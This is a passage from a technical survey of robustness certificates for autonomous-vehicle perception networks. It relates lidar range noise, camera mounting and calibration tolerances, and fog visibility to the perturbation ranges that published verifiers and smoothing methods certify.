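|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DCertify | Independent movement of every point | 0.01 per coordinate | About 1% of the object's size | Computer-designed shapes |
| PointGuard | Points modified, added or deleted | 30 modified points out of 2,048 | Largest number provable for each shape | Computer-designed shapes, indoor depth-camera scans |
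| TPC | Rotation, shear, twist and taper | Rotation of up to 10 degrees | Range of test angles | Shapes scaled to a unit ball |
| FreqCert | Total movement of all points | About 0.12 | Raised until certificates failed | Computer-designed shapes, scanned objects |

None of these sizes is based on a lidar's errors. Lorenz and colleagues also ran part of their method on real driving scans with up to 300,000 points, but only to show that it can compute bounds for transformations at that scale.

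The radius of 0.01 has no unit because Lorenz and colleagues move each shape's centre to the origin and scale the shape to fit into a sphere of radius 1. A car 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high has a half-diagonal of 2.54 m, so on this car the radius is

0.01 × 2.54 m ≈ 2.5 cm

For a beam parallel to a coordinate axis, the budget of 12 cm is almost five times the certified 2.5 cm. With range noise of 2 cm, about a fifth of the points would move more than 2.5 cm, so practically every scan of 1,000 points would fall outside the certified set. A lidar behind the car captures mainly its rear, which measures 1.8 by 1.5 m. If the software scales these points to the unit sphere, a distance of 0.01 corresponds to only 1.2 cm.

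The scaling can also spread an error from one point to all the others. If the point farthest from the centre moves outwards by 12 cm, the half-diagonal grows from 2.54 to 2.66 m, and the software shrinks the whole car by almost 5% to fit it into the sphere. Points near the surface of the sphere then move by nearly 0.05, although the lidar measured most of them correctly. A developer can avoid this by scaling every object by the same fixed length. Otherwise, they have to calculate the budget after the scaling.

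Certifying answers at even the small radius of 0.01 required training designed for certification. With ordinary training, a network that received 64 points per shape was 85.7% accurate, but 3DCertify could not certify any of its answers at that radius. With the specialized training, it was 77.6% accurate, and 3DCertify certified 91.4% of its correct answers.

FreqCert's 0.12 is a much larger number, but it limits the L2 length of all the movements together. Zhou and colleagues define robustness with a separate limit for each point, but their theorems and tests use the total. On the same car, again assuming shapes scaled to the unit sphere, 0.12 corresponds to 30 cm. If all 1,024 points in a test shape move equally far, each can move less than 1 cm. Range noise of 2 cm per point has an L2 length of 2 × √1,024 = 64 cm, so practically no scan would lie within the certified radius. Reading the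 30 cm as a limit for each point would lead to the wrong conclusion that the certificate more than covers the 12 cm budget.

Zhou and colleagues compared FreqCert with randomized smoothing, which certified nothing beyond a radius of 0.02. They used smoothing noise of σ = 0.5, which is 1.3 m on the car and would make most vehicles unrecognisable. The range noise of 2 cm is only 0.008 in the same units. Adding 2 cm noise along the beams and bounding the original network's failure probability, as with camera noise, would probably give more useful evidence about range noise than any of the certified radii.

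PointGuard addresses missing and false returns. It draws thousands of random samples of 16 points from the cloud, classifies each sample and takes the most common class. If 30 of 2,048 points have changed, about 79% of the samples contain none of them. In the worst case, the other 21% all switch from the winning class to the runner-up, so the certificate holds if the winner leads by more than 42 percentage points. PointGuard correctly classified 69.7% of the test shapes with a lead this large. Its guarantee has a small probability of being wrong because it estimates each class's share from a limited number of samples. *PointCert* (2023) offers the same kind of guarantee without this uncertainty.

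The ISO draft's probability of detection can be converted into a number of missing points. If each of 2,048 points independently has a 95% chance of being detected, an average of 102 are missing per scan, and more than about 150 are missing in only one scan in a million. Liu, Jia and Gong report a certified accuracy of 53.5% for 150 deleted points. But the assumption of independence is doubtful, and the certificate would not help with the car front that returned a single point.

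PointGuard puts no limit on how far a modified point moves, so it covers even large outliers. But it counts every point that moves at all as modified, and range noise moves all of them. 3DCertify and FreqCert assume that the number of points stays the same, so they don't cover points that vanish or appear. A real scan contains both kinds of error, and none of the four certificates covers them together.

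Chu and colleagues certified 69.2% of shapes for any rotation of up to 10 degrees. A twist or taper does not resemble any common lidar error, but a rotation could describe an angular error shared by all the points. For example, an error of 0.05 degrees in the lidar's direction turns a car 50 m away by only 0.05 degrees, but also moves it sideways by 4.4 cm. Chu and colleagues, like Lorenz and colleagues, leave out sideways movement because centring the shape removes it. This is reasonable for a classifier, but a network that locates the car needs its position.

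Detecting objects in a whole scan is harder than classifying one isolated shape, and the evidence on detectors' robustness comes from tests. *Robust Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection via Detachable Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes adding Gaussian noise to real driving scans. As the noise setting rose from 0.01 to 0.15, mean average precision fell from 67.8 to 1.2 for a baseline detector and from 68.7 to 7.5 for one built to resist noise. The noise was in normalised units, so these figures do not show the effect of 2 cm of noise. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that attacks on the points reduced detection even of nearby objects, and that denser point clouds did not make detectors more robust.

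### Verifying a lidar sign classifier from a sensor model

*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) derives the set of inputs from a model of the lidar and the scene. In the simulated scene, a lidar with 32 × 32 beams faces a flat square, triangular or circular sign. The network receives the 1,024 measured distances and classifies the sign's shape. The lidar can be anywhere between 30 and 60 length units from the sign and up to 45 degrees to either side.

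Their program, Tiler, divides these positions into 5,400 small cells per shape. For each cell and each beam, it calculates the smallest and largest distance the beam could measure from any position in the cell, and widens this interval at both ends to allow for noise. The 1,024 intervals for each cell form a box, and a complete verifier checks whether the network classifies the shape correctly for every input in that box.

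The simulated noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.3 units, which is 0.1% of the lidar's maximum range of 300 units. Tiler widens each interval by five standard deviations, or 1.5 units. A single reading stays within five standard deviations with probability 0.9999994. If the errors are independent, all 1,024 readings do so with probability of about 0.9994, which Yang and Rinard state as more than 0.999. The union bound gives practically the same figure without assuming independence.

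This perturbation budget has a stated coverage, which most published certificates lack. Even so, at ten scans per second, a scan would fall outside its box about once every three minutes. Reducing that rate to one scan in a million would require a bound of 6.1 standard deviations, which would increase the noise allowance from 1.5 to 1.8 units.

The 0.1% figure comes from an idealised lidar model, not from measurements of a particular device. For a lidar with a maximum range of 100 m, it would mean noise of 10 cm, about five times the 2 cm typical of the measured lidars, so the assumption is conservative for range noise. A developer could replace the figure with a measured value for each distance and reflectivity without changing the method.

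Tiler verified 96.9% of the cells in just under five hours. With cells half as wide in each dimension, it verified 98.6% in about ten hours. The network classified triangular signs correctly everywhere. In the cells that failed, some counterexamples did not look like the true shape, because the box includes inputs that the scene cannot produce. Others did, so the network may have a real weakness there.

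The result proves that the answer is correct, not just stable, at every position in a verified cell, because the scene model provides the true shape.

The simulated lidar always measures the first object that a beam hits, so the model has no missing returns, ghost points or blooming. The boxes do contain some interstitial points, which lie between the sign and whatever is behind it. If a beam hits the sign from one position in a cell and misses it from another, its interval covers that whole gap. But if a beam aimed at the middle of the sign returns nothing and the software records the maximum range, the scan falls far outside the box.

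Tiler can at least detect such cases by checking whether a new input lies in any of its boxes. In a similar experiment with simulated camera images, it accepted all 500 valid images and rejected all 1,000 that were corrupted or came from a different scene. The faster version of this check took 0.04 seconds per image, which would fit between scans from a lidar running at ten scans per second.

A more realistic model of the lidar would bring the method closer to use on the road. The simulation in *Development of High-Fidelity Automotive LiDAR Sensor Model with Standardized Interfaces* reproduced the loss of the 10% plate beyond 30 m, and the one in *Performance Evaluation of MEMS-Based Automotive LiDAR Sensor and Its Simulation Model* matched the real lidar's measurements of the car to within 1 cm. However, the simulation of the plate includes the lidar's algorithm for finding echoes in a noisy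 signal. Using it in Tiler would require working out limits on that algorithm's output for every position in a cell, including positions where an echo is barely strong enough to detect.

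## Calibration and mounting tolerances as parameter ranges

Averaging does not remove the error caused by a crooked sensor. The pose of a camera or lidar consists of three position coordinates and three angles, called yaw (turned left or right), pitch (tilted up or down) and roll (rotated about the viewing direction). The vehicle's software stores these six numbers as the extrinsic calibration and uses them to calculate where a pixel or a lidar point lies in the world.

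### A moved camera and a wrong stored pose

If a camera turns in its bracket, its pixels change, and a road-sign classifier that receives only pixels can fail regardless of the calibration stored in software. If the camera has not moved but the factory measured its yaw incorrectly, the pixels are unaffected, but software that projects them onto a map, or projects lidar points into the image, misplaces them.

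A moved camera and a wrong stored pose need different certificates. If the camera has moved, the perturbation set contains the images it would record from every pose in the parameter range. If the stored pose is wrong, the image stays fixed and the stored pose values vary, so the certifier has to include the projection step as well as the network.

A camera that moves after calibration causes both faults in a system that uses the stored pose, because that pose no longer matches the new images. Recalibration corrects the stored pose but does not undo the change in the pixels unless the software also warps each image back to the original view.

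### How far the image moves

A camera's focal length f, measured in pixels, converts angles into distances on the image. Turning the camera by an angle θ shifts the centre of the image by f · tan θ. Moving it sideways by a distance s shifts an object at distance Z by f · s/Z. For a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this gives the following shifts:

| Movement of the camera | Shift in the image |
|---|---|
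| Yaw of 0.1 degrees | 1.7 pixels |
| Yaw of 0.5 degrees | 8.7 pixels |
| 10 cm sideways, object at 20 m | 5 pixels |
| 10 cm sideways, object at 100 m | 1 pixel |
| 10 cm forwards, object at 20 m, 800 pixels from the centre | 4 pixels |
| Roll of 0.1 degrees, 800 pixels from the centre | 1.4 pixels |

A rotation shifts near and far objects equally in the image, whereas a change of position mainly affects near ones. A bracket 1 mm out of place shifts an object at 20 m by only 0.05 pixels, so the angles usually matter more on a car. Yaw also has a larger effect towards the sides of the image. A yaw of 0.1 degrees shifts an object 800 pixels from the centre by 2.9 pixels, compared with 1.7 at the centre.

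These small shifts can change pixel values by a large amount. If a black digit on a sign has the value 20 and the white background next to it has the value 230, a one-pixel shift across that edge changes a value by 210 levels. An L-infinity set then needs a radius of 210/255 to include the shifted image, but no classifier can be robust at a radius above 127.5/255.

If the value changes evenly between neighbouring pixels, even a shift of a tenth of a pixel changes it by 21 levels, which is more than the largest radius in the road-sign benchmark. A radius of 8/255 covers a shift of only 0.04 pixels, or a yaw of about 0.002 degrees. The certificate therefore needs a parameter range in degrees and metres.

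### Finding the tolerance

The range should start from the error of the factory calibration. Calibration software typically uses photographs of a board with a known pattern and adjusts the pose until the predicted positions of the pattern's corners match the photographs as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch, called the reprojection error, is a common measure of calibration quality, but it is weak evidence because the software chose the pose to minimize it.

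A position error can mask a yaw error during calibration, for example. If every board stands 2 m from the camera, a yaw error of 0.1 degrees shifts the pattern by 1.7 pixels, and a position error of 3.5 mm in the opposite direction shifts it back, so the reprojection error is almost zero. For an object at 50 m, the position error offsets only 0.07 of the 1.7 pixels, and the software places the object about 8 cm too far to one side. Using boards at several distances would reveal the error.

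Liu, Twigg and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Camera-to-Mocap Calibration and Verification for Large-Scale Multi-Camera Data Capture*, compared the error on calibration data with the error in an independent check for a headset with four fisheye cameras. They calibrated the cameras against a motion-capture system, which tracks reflective markers in a room. For the check, they separately recorded another device whose printed pattern and reflective markers share the same centre. The average error was 0.10 pixels on the calibration data and 0.31 pixels in the check. The camera with the smallest error on the calibration data, 0.08 pixels, had the largest in the check, 0.44 pixels.

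These are averages over the image, and a poor calibration can be accurate in the middle and wrong at the edges. Liu and colleagues found this pattern when they mapped the error by position. Their check also constrains depth errors less well than sideways errors. They then had people put the headset on and take it off repeatedly, and lightly disturbed the markers. The error grew over five successive checks.

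Drift measured on a headset does not predict drift on a car, so automotive developers need independent checks on many production vehicles, repeated after temperature and vibration tests. Heat alone can matter. Suppose a camera sits on two 10 cm aluminium legs that stand 5 cm apart. If one leg is 20 °C warmer than the other, it becomes 0.046 mm longer and tilts the camera by 0.05 degrees, which shifts the image by 0.9 pixels.

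Vibration can shift a bracket permanently, which a calibration before and after a shaker test would reveal. It also makes the camera's angle oscillate while the car is moving. Luggage that lowers the rear of a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase by 5 cm also pitches the car and its camera upwards by about 1.1 degrees. The camera's pose relative to the body is still correct, but the road moves by 18 pixels in the image.

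Many vehicles also re-estimate the camera's pose while driving, for example from the apparent motion of the road. This can narrow the range, but only down to the smallest error the software reliably detects. Suppose its estimate of yaw has a standard deviation of 0.02 degrees, and the developer accepts one false alarm in a million checks. The alarm threshold must then be 4.9 standard deviations, or about 0.10 degrees. A drift of that size triggers the alarm in only half of the checks. The chance that a single check misses the drift falls to one in a million only when the drift reaches about 0.19 degrees.

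Averaging repeated checks makes it possible to detect smaller drifts if the checks' errors are independent. Averaging does not remove a bias that persists from check to check, which could arise if the software misestimates the slope of the road. The developer has to add this bias to the range, along with any drift that can build up between checks.

A mounting error, such as a crooked camera, can also last for years, whereas noise changes with every frame. If one car in a thousand is outside the parameter range, the certificates may not apply to any frame that car records.

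### From a camera pose to limits on each pixel

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, calculate how pixel values depend on the camera's pose for flat objects such as signs and road markings. Two views of the same flat surface are related by a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that converts positions in one image into positions in the other:

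H = K · (R − t · nᵀ/d) · K⁻¹

K contains the focal length and the centre of the image. R is the camera's rotation, t is its change of position, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and d is the surface's distance from the camera. The method assumes that lens distortion is known and that nothing moves in front of the surface as the viewpoint changes.

The formula requires a flat surface only if the camera changes position. If the camera only turns about its own centre, t is zero and no object shifts relative to another, so the formula holds for any scene. This is useful for mounting errors, where the angles tend to matter most.

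The calculation starts with one pixel of the new image and uses the inverse matrix to find where its value comes from in the original. For a yaw of ψ and a pixel in column u, that point lies in column

u₀ = x_c + f · (f · sin ψ + (u − x_c) · cos ψ) / (f · cos ψ − (u − x_c) · sin ψ)

where x_c is the central column. For a pixel at the centre, this is x_c + f · tan ψ, the same shift as before. The point usually falls between pixels, so the method takes a weighted average of the four nearest values. Repeating this for every ψ in the range gives a curve of the pixel's value against yaw.

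A verifier needs straight lines that stay above and below this curve. Durand and colleagues adapt a procedure by Batten and colleagues that evaluates the curve at sample angles and fits lines to the samples. The curve may still cross a line between samples. To rule this out, the program calculates the maximum rate at which the gap between the curve and the line can change.

Suppose that rate is 4,000 levels per degree, and the curve just touches the lower line at both ends of an interval 0.1 degrees wide. Between those ends, the curve could lie as much as 4,000 × 0.1/2 = 200 levels below the line. In an interval one sixty-fourth as wide, it could lie only about 3 levels below. The program keeps splitting intervals until it has found the largest possible crossing to within a small tolerance, then moves the line by that amount to make it a proven limit.

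The limits for all pixels depend on the same yaw angle, and a verifier can use this dependence. Boxes like those in the MetaRoom benchmark instead allow one pixel to take its value from one end of the range while its neighbour takes its value from the other.

### Results for road signs and runways

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three data sets. The table gives the share of images on which the verifier proved that a correct answer stays the same.

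| Movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5 degrees | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5 degrees | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0 to 5 degrees | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forwards, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

For the road signs, 178 of the 600 problems timed out, so it is unknown whether the network is robust in those cases. Verification took about 89 minutes on average. A counterexample is not always a real failure, because the straight lines also allow some images that no camera pose produces.

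Turning a small photograph leaves part of its edge without data, which the main experiments filled with black. Mirroring the picture at its edge instead raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified for yaw up to 2.5 degrees from 34% to 42%, but made no difference for the road signs.

The five-degree angle, which sounds far larger than any plausible mounting error, depends on the assumed focal length. These data sets contain small images without camera data, so Durand and colleagues chose focal lengths that gave reasonable changes. The angles at which their yaw formula breaks down imply a focal length of roughly 1.5 times the image's width. At that focal length, five degrees shifts the image by about 13% of its width, or 4 pixels for an image 30 pixels wide.

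On the camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 60 cm sign at 20 m is also 30 pixels wide, and a yaw of 0.23 degrees shifts it by 4 pixels. If the classifier always received the same part of the camera image, the tested range would be close to the detection limit of 0.19 degrees in the earlier example. In practice, other software finds the sign and crops the image around it, which cancels most of the shift. The classifier then has to tolerate errors in the crop's position and small changes in perspective. Developers should therefore convert both the tolerance and the tested range into pixels at the network's input before comparing them.

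Smaller ranges are easier to certify. The share of MNIST images certified against yaw fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10 degrees. The result for road signs at 5 degrees therefore does not rule out certificates for a tighter mounting tolerance.

The second test used a network that decides whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between landing and going around. The verifier certified 16% of the images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. Neither range comes from a measured mounting tolerance. One degree is about five times the detection limit in the example. Ten centimetres is more than a bracket should move, but at a focal length of 1,000 pixels it would shift a runway 500 m away by only 0.2 pixels, so 16% is a poor result. The network was not trained for robustness, and better training might raise both figures.

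### Smoothing over camera poses

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, apply randomized smoothing to the camera's pose instead of its pixels. Their method draws random movements, renders the image that the camera would see from each new pose, and combines the network's predictions for all of them. For movement along or about one axis, the answer stays the same up to a distance or angle of

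½ · σ · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where σ is the standard deviation of the random movements, pA is a lower bound on the winning class's average probability, and pB is an upper bound on the runner-up's. With σ = 10 cm, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified distance is 12.8 cm. Unlike pixel noise, this noise has only one dimension, so the radius has a direct physical meaning at any image resolution.

The method needs a dense three-dimensional model of the scene to render the new views. Hu and colleagues built MetaRoom for this purpose, a simulated room with 20 objects and a point every 2.5 mm. Using 1,000 random movements per image, they certified 81.7% of the test images with 99% confidence for movements of up to 10 cm towards or away from the object. They also tested sideways and vertical movements of up to 5 cm, roll of up to 7 degrees, and pitch and yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, one axis at a time.

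The objects were 2.8 m from the camera, so a 5 cm sideways movement had the same effect as a 36 cm movement would at 20 m. One ordinary network classified 88.3% of the images correctly without movement, but only 63.3% correctly under all 100 sampled sideways movements. For the smoothed version of the same network, the figures were 86.7% and 80.0%.

A car has no such model of the road ahead, but it doesn't need one for pure rotations, because the homography can produce the new views from the photograph, except for a strip at the edge. A camera with a slightly wider view than the network requires would capture that strip.

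Two later papers reduce the computation required. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) uses the point cloud to bound each pixel's value and passes the bounds to ordinary verifiers, so its guarantee is deterministic. For small movements, it takes less computation than smoothing. *Pixel-Wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness Against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) adds random noise to the pixels instead of the camera's pose, so it needs fewer rendered views.

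The deterministic results so far concern very small movements. The example movements Kaulen and colleagues give for the MetaRoom benchmark are one ten-thousandth the size of the ranges Hu and colleagues tested with smoothing. A mounting tolerance of 0.1 degrees is 400 times the benchmark's rotation, so a verifier would have to cover it with hundreds of ranges that size or handle much wider ones.

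### Separate objects and six dimensions

When a camera changes position, near objects shift further in the image than distant ones, so a single homography cannot describe the change. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the scene into objects, each with its own movement. Its program finds linear bounds on the pixels of each object and on the mask marking its outline, then combines them into bounds for the whole image. It passes these bounds through the controller and a model of the physical system to obtain every state the system could reach next.

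The guarantee is worst-case and can extend over several time steps, though the limits get looser with each step. The tests used simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Calculating the image limits for one step took up to 26 seconds. The parameter ranges came from the system's possible starting states, such as an arm at an angle of 40 to 45 degrees, not from camera mounting tolerances. The method requires a scene that divides neatly into known objects, and a street is much harder to divide this way than a cart and a pole.

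Real mounting errors combine changes in all six pose parameters. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) vary all six for a fixed camera in a robot arm simulation, each angle by up to 1 degree and each position coordinate by up to 1 mm. They list calibration error, mounting shifts and thermal deformation as reasons for the camera to move, but they chose these limits rather than deriving them from measurements. For an object 1 m away, a 1 degree rotation has the same effect as a 17 mm sideways movement, so the three angles account for nearly all of the disturbance.

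For each of 200 starting situations, one random pose was drawn and the change in the arm's commands was recorded. The 199th smallest change served as a limit that, by conformal prediction, a new random case stays within with at least 99% probability. Special training lowered the limit's median over three training runs from 0.191 to 0.111, in the units of the arm's commands.

That guarantee is an average over poses and situations. A robot whose camera sits near a corner of the box might exceed the limit every time, because the camera's pose does not change between tasks. In a fleet of cars, the 99% guarantee could hold even if every car exceeded the limit occasionally, or if one car in a hundred exceeded it constantly. A worst-case certificate would rule out both cases.

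| Work | Main requirement | Guarantee | Range and its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durand and colleagues | Flat surface, or rotation only | Worst case for the original network | 0 to 5 degrees and 0 to 1 m; 1 degree and 10 cm for runways; test values |
| Hu and colleagues | Dense model of the scene | 99% confidence for the smoothed classifier, one axis at a time | ±2.5 to ±7 degrees, ±5 to ±10 cm; test values |
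| Estornell and colleagues | Known objects and a model of the system's motion | Worst case for the controller over several steps | Possible starting states |
| Huang and colleagues | Poses drawn from a stated distribution | 99% probability for a new random case | ±1 degree and ±1 mm; prescribed |

The homography method best suits a sign classifier behind a windscreen because signs are flat and the guarantee covers the network that runs in the car. Smoothing is more practical for larger networks and wider parameter ranges, if the developer can render the views.

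### Errors in the stored pose

A wrong stored yaw of 0.1 degrees places an object at 50 m about 9 cm too far to one side. A wrong pitch can do much more damage if the software finds distances by assuming that the road is flat. From a camera 1.5 m above the road, a point 50 m ahead appears 0.03 radians below the horizon. If the stored pitch is wrong by 0.1 degrees, or 0.0017 radians, the software may calculate a distance of

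1.5 m / (0.03 − 0.0017) ≈ 53 m

An error of 0.5 degrees gives about 70 m. When software combines camera and lidar data, the same angular errors misalign the two. A pedestrian 50 cm wide at 50 m is 10 pixels wide in the image. A yaw error of 0.5 degrees shifts the lidar points by nearly the pedestrian's full width, so most of them land on the background.

Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MapLightning*, tested this fault on networks that draw a map of lane dividers, crossings and road edges from a car's cameras. They added Gaussian noise to the stored rotations or positions of all the cameras and left the images unchanged. Their baseline uses the stored poses to project image features onto a grid seen from above. The scores are mean average precision:

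| Data set | No added error | Largest rotation error | Largest position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 26.7 | 12.8 | 7.5 |
| Argoverse 2 | 53.1 | 28.4 | 23.5 |

The scoring helps explain the sensitivity, because a yaw error of 1 degree moves a feature 30 m away by 0.52 m, and the strictest threshold counts a predicted line as correct only if it lies within 0.5 m of the true one. The other two thresholds are 1.0 and 1.5 m. Zheng and colleagues took the test procedure from earlier work on map construction, so their results show how the score declines as errors grow, but not how large the errors are in a production car.

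Their own network kept its scores of 35.3 and 63.3 at every noise level. This was certain in advance, because the network does not use the stored poses and so the noise changed none of its inputs. The network has to learn the cameras' arrangement from its training images. If a camera physically turns, the pixels no longer match that arrangement, and recalibration cannot help because the network does not use the corrected poses. A developer who chooses such a network avoids errors from the stored poses but has to examine physical camera movement more carefully.

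Certificates for sensor fusion have so far not covered errors in a sensor's stored pose. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) certifies detectors that combine a camera image with lidar points. Its perturbation set covers a car ahead that turns or changes its distance, which both sensors measure correctly. The set does not include the inconsistent measurements that a wrong stored pose produces.

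The method adds separate amounts of random noise to the image and the points, and uses the median of the detector's outputs. It then tests a grid of angles or distances. Between grid points, it limits how much the inputs can differ from the nearest tested case. If the image differs by at most Mx and the points by at most Mp, both as L2 lengths, and the noise levels are σx and σp, the median confidence cannot fall below the percentile

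Φ(−√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²))

of the noisy outputs at the worst grid point. If the two ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, for example, the square root is 0.5 and the certified confidence is the 31st percentile. In 62 simulated scenes, *COMMIT* certified confident detection in all of them when the car ahead rotated, and sufficient overlap between the predicted and true boxes in 53%. The limits between grid points rest on an assumption about how the inputs change, which its authors checked by experiment.

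The same method could cover an error in the stored rotation for fusion networks whose software converts all lidar points into the camera's coordinates before passing them to the network. The error then has the same effect as turning the points while the image stays the same. For 100,000 points at 20 m, a turn of 0.1 degrees moves the input by about 11 m in L2 distance, but a grid with 100 steps reduces the difference between neighbouring cases to 11 cm. The assumption about the inputs would hold exactly, because the distance each point moves grows steadily with the angle.

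Certification is simpler for networks that take the stored pose as an input. The three stored angles are ordinary numbers, so a developer can add Gaussian noise to them and apply the smoothing formula of Cohen and colleagues directly, at least when the outputs are classes. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 degrees and a winning probability of at least 0.99, the certificate covers errors of up to 0.23 degrees. This would include the detection limit of 0.19 degrees if that limit applied to the three angles combined. The image does not change, so the network computes its features only once. In the map-construction baseline, the remaining steps take 28.5 milliseconds, so 1,000 noisy copies would take about half a minute per scene, which is too slow for driving but fast enough for tests before release.

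## Weather, lighting and lens effects as parameter ranges

Fog washes out a sign in the image even when the camera is noise-free and perfectly mounted. It can make a black digit almost as bright as the white background around it, a change of 150 levels or more. As with a turned camera, the certificate therefore needs a range for a parameter, such as visibility in metres.

### Fog and visibility

Droplets in fog scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight into it. The standard model adds the two effects:

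observed = scene · exp(−β · distance) + airlight · (1 − exp(−β · distance))

Fog can be modelled by computing the brightness at the camera as scene × exp(−βd) + airlight × (1 − exp(−βd)), where d is the distance to the object in metres. Scene is the object's brightness in clear air, airlight is the brightness of fog too thick to see through, and the attenuation coefficient β, measured per metre, describes the fog's density. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Dense Foggy Scene* (2018) uses this model to add fog to street photographs. With β = 0.015 and a sign 50 m away, exp(−0.75) is 0.47, so 47% of the sign's light reaches the camera and the fog adds 53% of the airlight.

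Weather services report visibility, not β. WMO, the World Meteorological Organization, defines daytime visibility as the greatest distance at which a person can see and recognise a black object against the horizon sky. A black object sends out no light of its own, so in the model its contrast with the sky is exp(−β · distance). The visibility V is the distance at which this contrast falls to the smallest value a person can detect. Two values are in use:

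- 5% contrast: β = 2.996/V
- 2% contrast: β = 3.912/V

IALA's *Meteorological Visibility*, a dictionary entry for marine navigation, gives 5% as the agreed threshold for practical observations and 2% for ideal laboratory conditions. Scripps Institution of Oceanography (1979) also found that reported visibility fits a threshold of 5%. Automatic weather stations measure the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes this as close, but not identical, to contrast visibility. A developer who takes visibility from weather data should therefore normally use 5%. The 2% definition makes β 31% larger for the same visibility.

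Fog means a visibility below 1 km, or a β of at least 0.003 under the 5% definition. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) uses values from 0.005 to 0.06, or visibilities from 600 m down to 50 m. If the operational design domain excludes visibility below 200 m, β has to reach only 0.015, provided the car can accurately detect when it leaves that domain. If it can overestimate visibility by 20%, the true visibility may be 167 m when the car estimates 200 m, so the range has to extend to 0.018.

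### Certifying haze as a blend

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, certify road-sign classifiers against haze. They blend every pixel value x with a fog colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε) · x + ε · C

In this formula, ε is the strength of the haze, from 0 for the original image to 1 for uniform fog. The formula is linear in ε, so a verifier can treat ε as the only free input and prove that the predicted class stays correct for every strength from 0 up to a limit. A binary search then finds the strength at which the proof first fails.

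Paterson and colleagues applied this to two small networks with accuracies of 81.6% and 84.7%, using 30 images of one speed-limit sign. For comparison, they searched for the smallest L-infinity change that causes an error. The table shows three of the images.

| Image | L-infinity, network 1A | L-infinity, network 1B | Haze, network 1A | Haze, network 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
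| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |

On image 4, network 1B looks more robust by L-infinity distance, but network 1A withstands more haze. The L-infinity ranking seems to depend on a single search step, because all the published values are 0.002, 0.006 or 0.010, which suggests that the search moved in steps of about one level. Image 114 is stronger evidence that the two measures differ, because both networks have the same L-infinity value there, yet one withstands twice as much haze.

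The proof also covers strengths that a test might skip. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, testing first found an error at a strength of 0.365, but the verifier found one at 0.072. The network was wrong from 0.072 to at least 0.15, right at 0.18 and 0.2, and wrong again at 0.365.

### From haze strength to metres

If C is the airlight, the blend matches the fog model with

ε = 1 − exp(−β · distance)

Solving for the distance gives −ln(1 − ε)/β. With a visibility of 200 m and the 2% definition, β is 0.0196. Network 1A's limit of 0.623 on image 4 then corresponds to a sign about 50 m away, and network 1B's limit of 0.525 corresponds to 38 m. Under the 5% definition, the distances are 65 m and 50 m.

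If the car has to read this sign from 60 m in such fog, the required strength is 0.69 under the 2% definition and 0.59 under the 5% definition, so network 1A fails under the first and passes under the second. A safety argument that gives a visibility without its definition is therefore ambiguous.

These distances are probably too optimistic. Fog mixes light, but DeepCert mixes stored pixel values, which have usually passed through a tone curve. Suppose a digit and its background have 1% and 60% of the fog's brightness, the fog is at full scale, and the tone curve is the power of 1/2.2 used earlier. In clear air, the digit and background are 171 levels apart. Real fog of strength 0.5 reduces the difference to 43 levels, but blending the stored values reduces it only to 85. Based on this contrast alone, a blend of 0.623 is similar to real fog of strength 0.34, which puts the sign at 21 m instead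 of 50 m. A developer can avoid the error by applying the fog before the tone curve. Each pixel value then follows a smooth curve as ε changes, and a certifier can bound it with straight lines, as Durand and colleagues did for yaw.

### What uniform haze leaves out

A single strength works for a sign, because the whole sign is at nearly the same distance from the camera, but not for a road scene. With 200 m visibility and the 5% definition, the strength is 0.26 for a car at 20 m and 0.78 for one at 100 m. The set can still have β as its only parameter, but the developer needs the distance to the object in every pixel. Inaccurate distances produce visible artefacts, as *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* notes about an older collection of artificial fog images.

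Fog and light are also uniform in this model. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) uses a single β for each version of its synthetic images, which rules out patches of denser fog. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene* (2019) states that the airlight is constant across the image. This assumption fails at night because headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly.

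*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) tried the fog formula on networks that steer a car in the driving simulator CARLA. The formula reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, with an R² of 0.848 for road-area pixels, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. This shows that two kinds of fog can look alike and still affect a network differently. The experiment does not show which is closer to reality, because the simulator's fog is artificial too.

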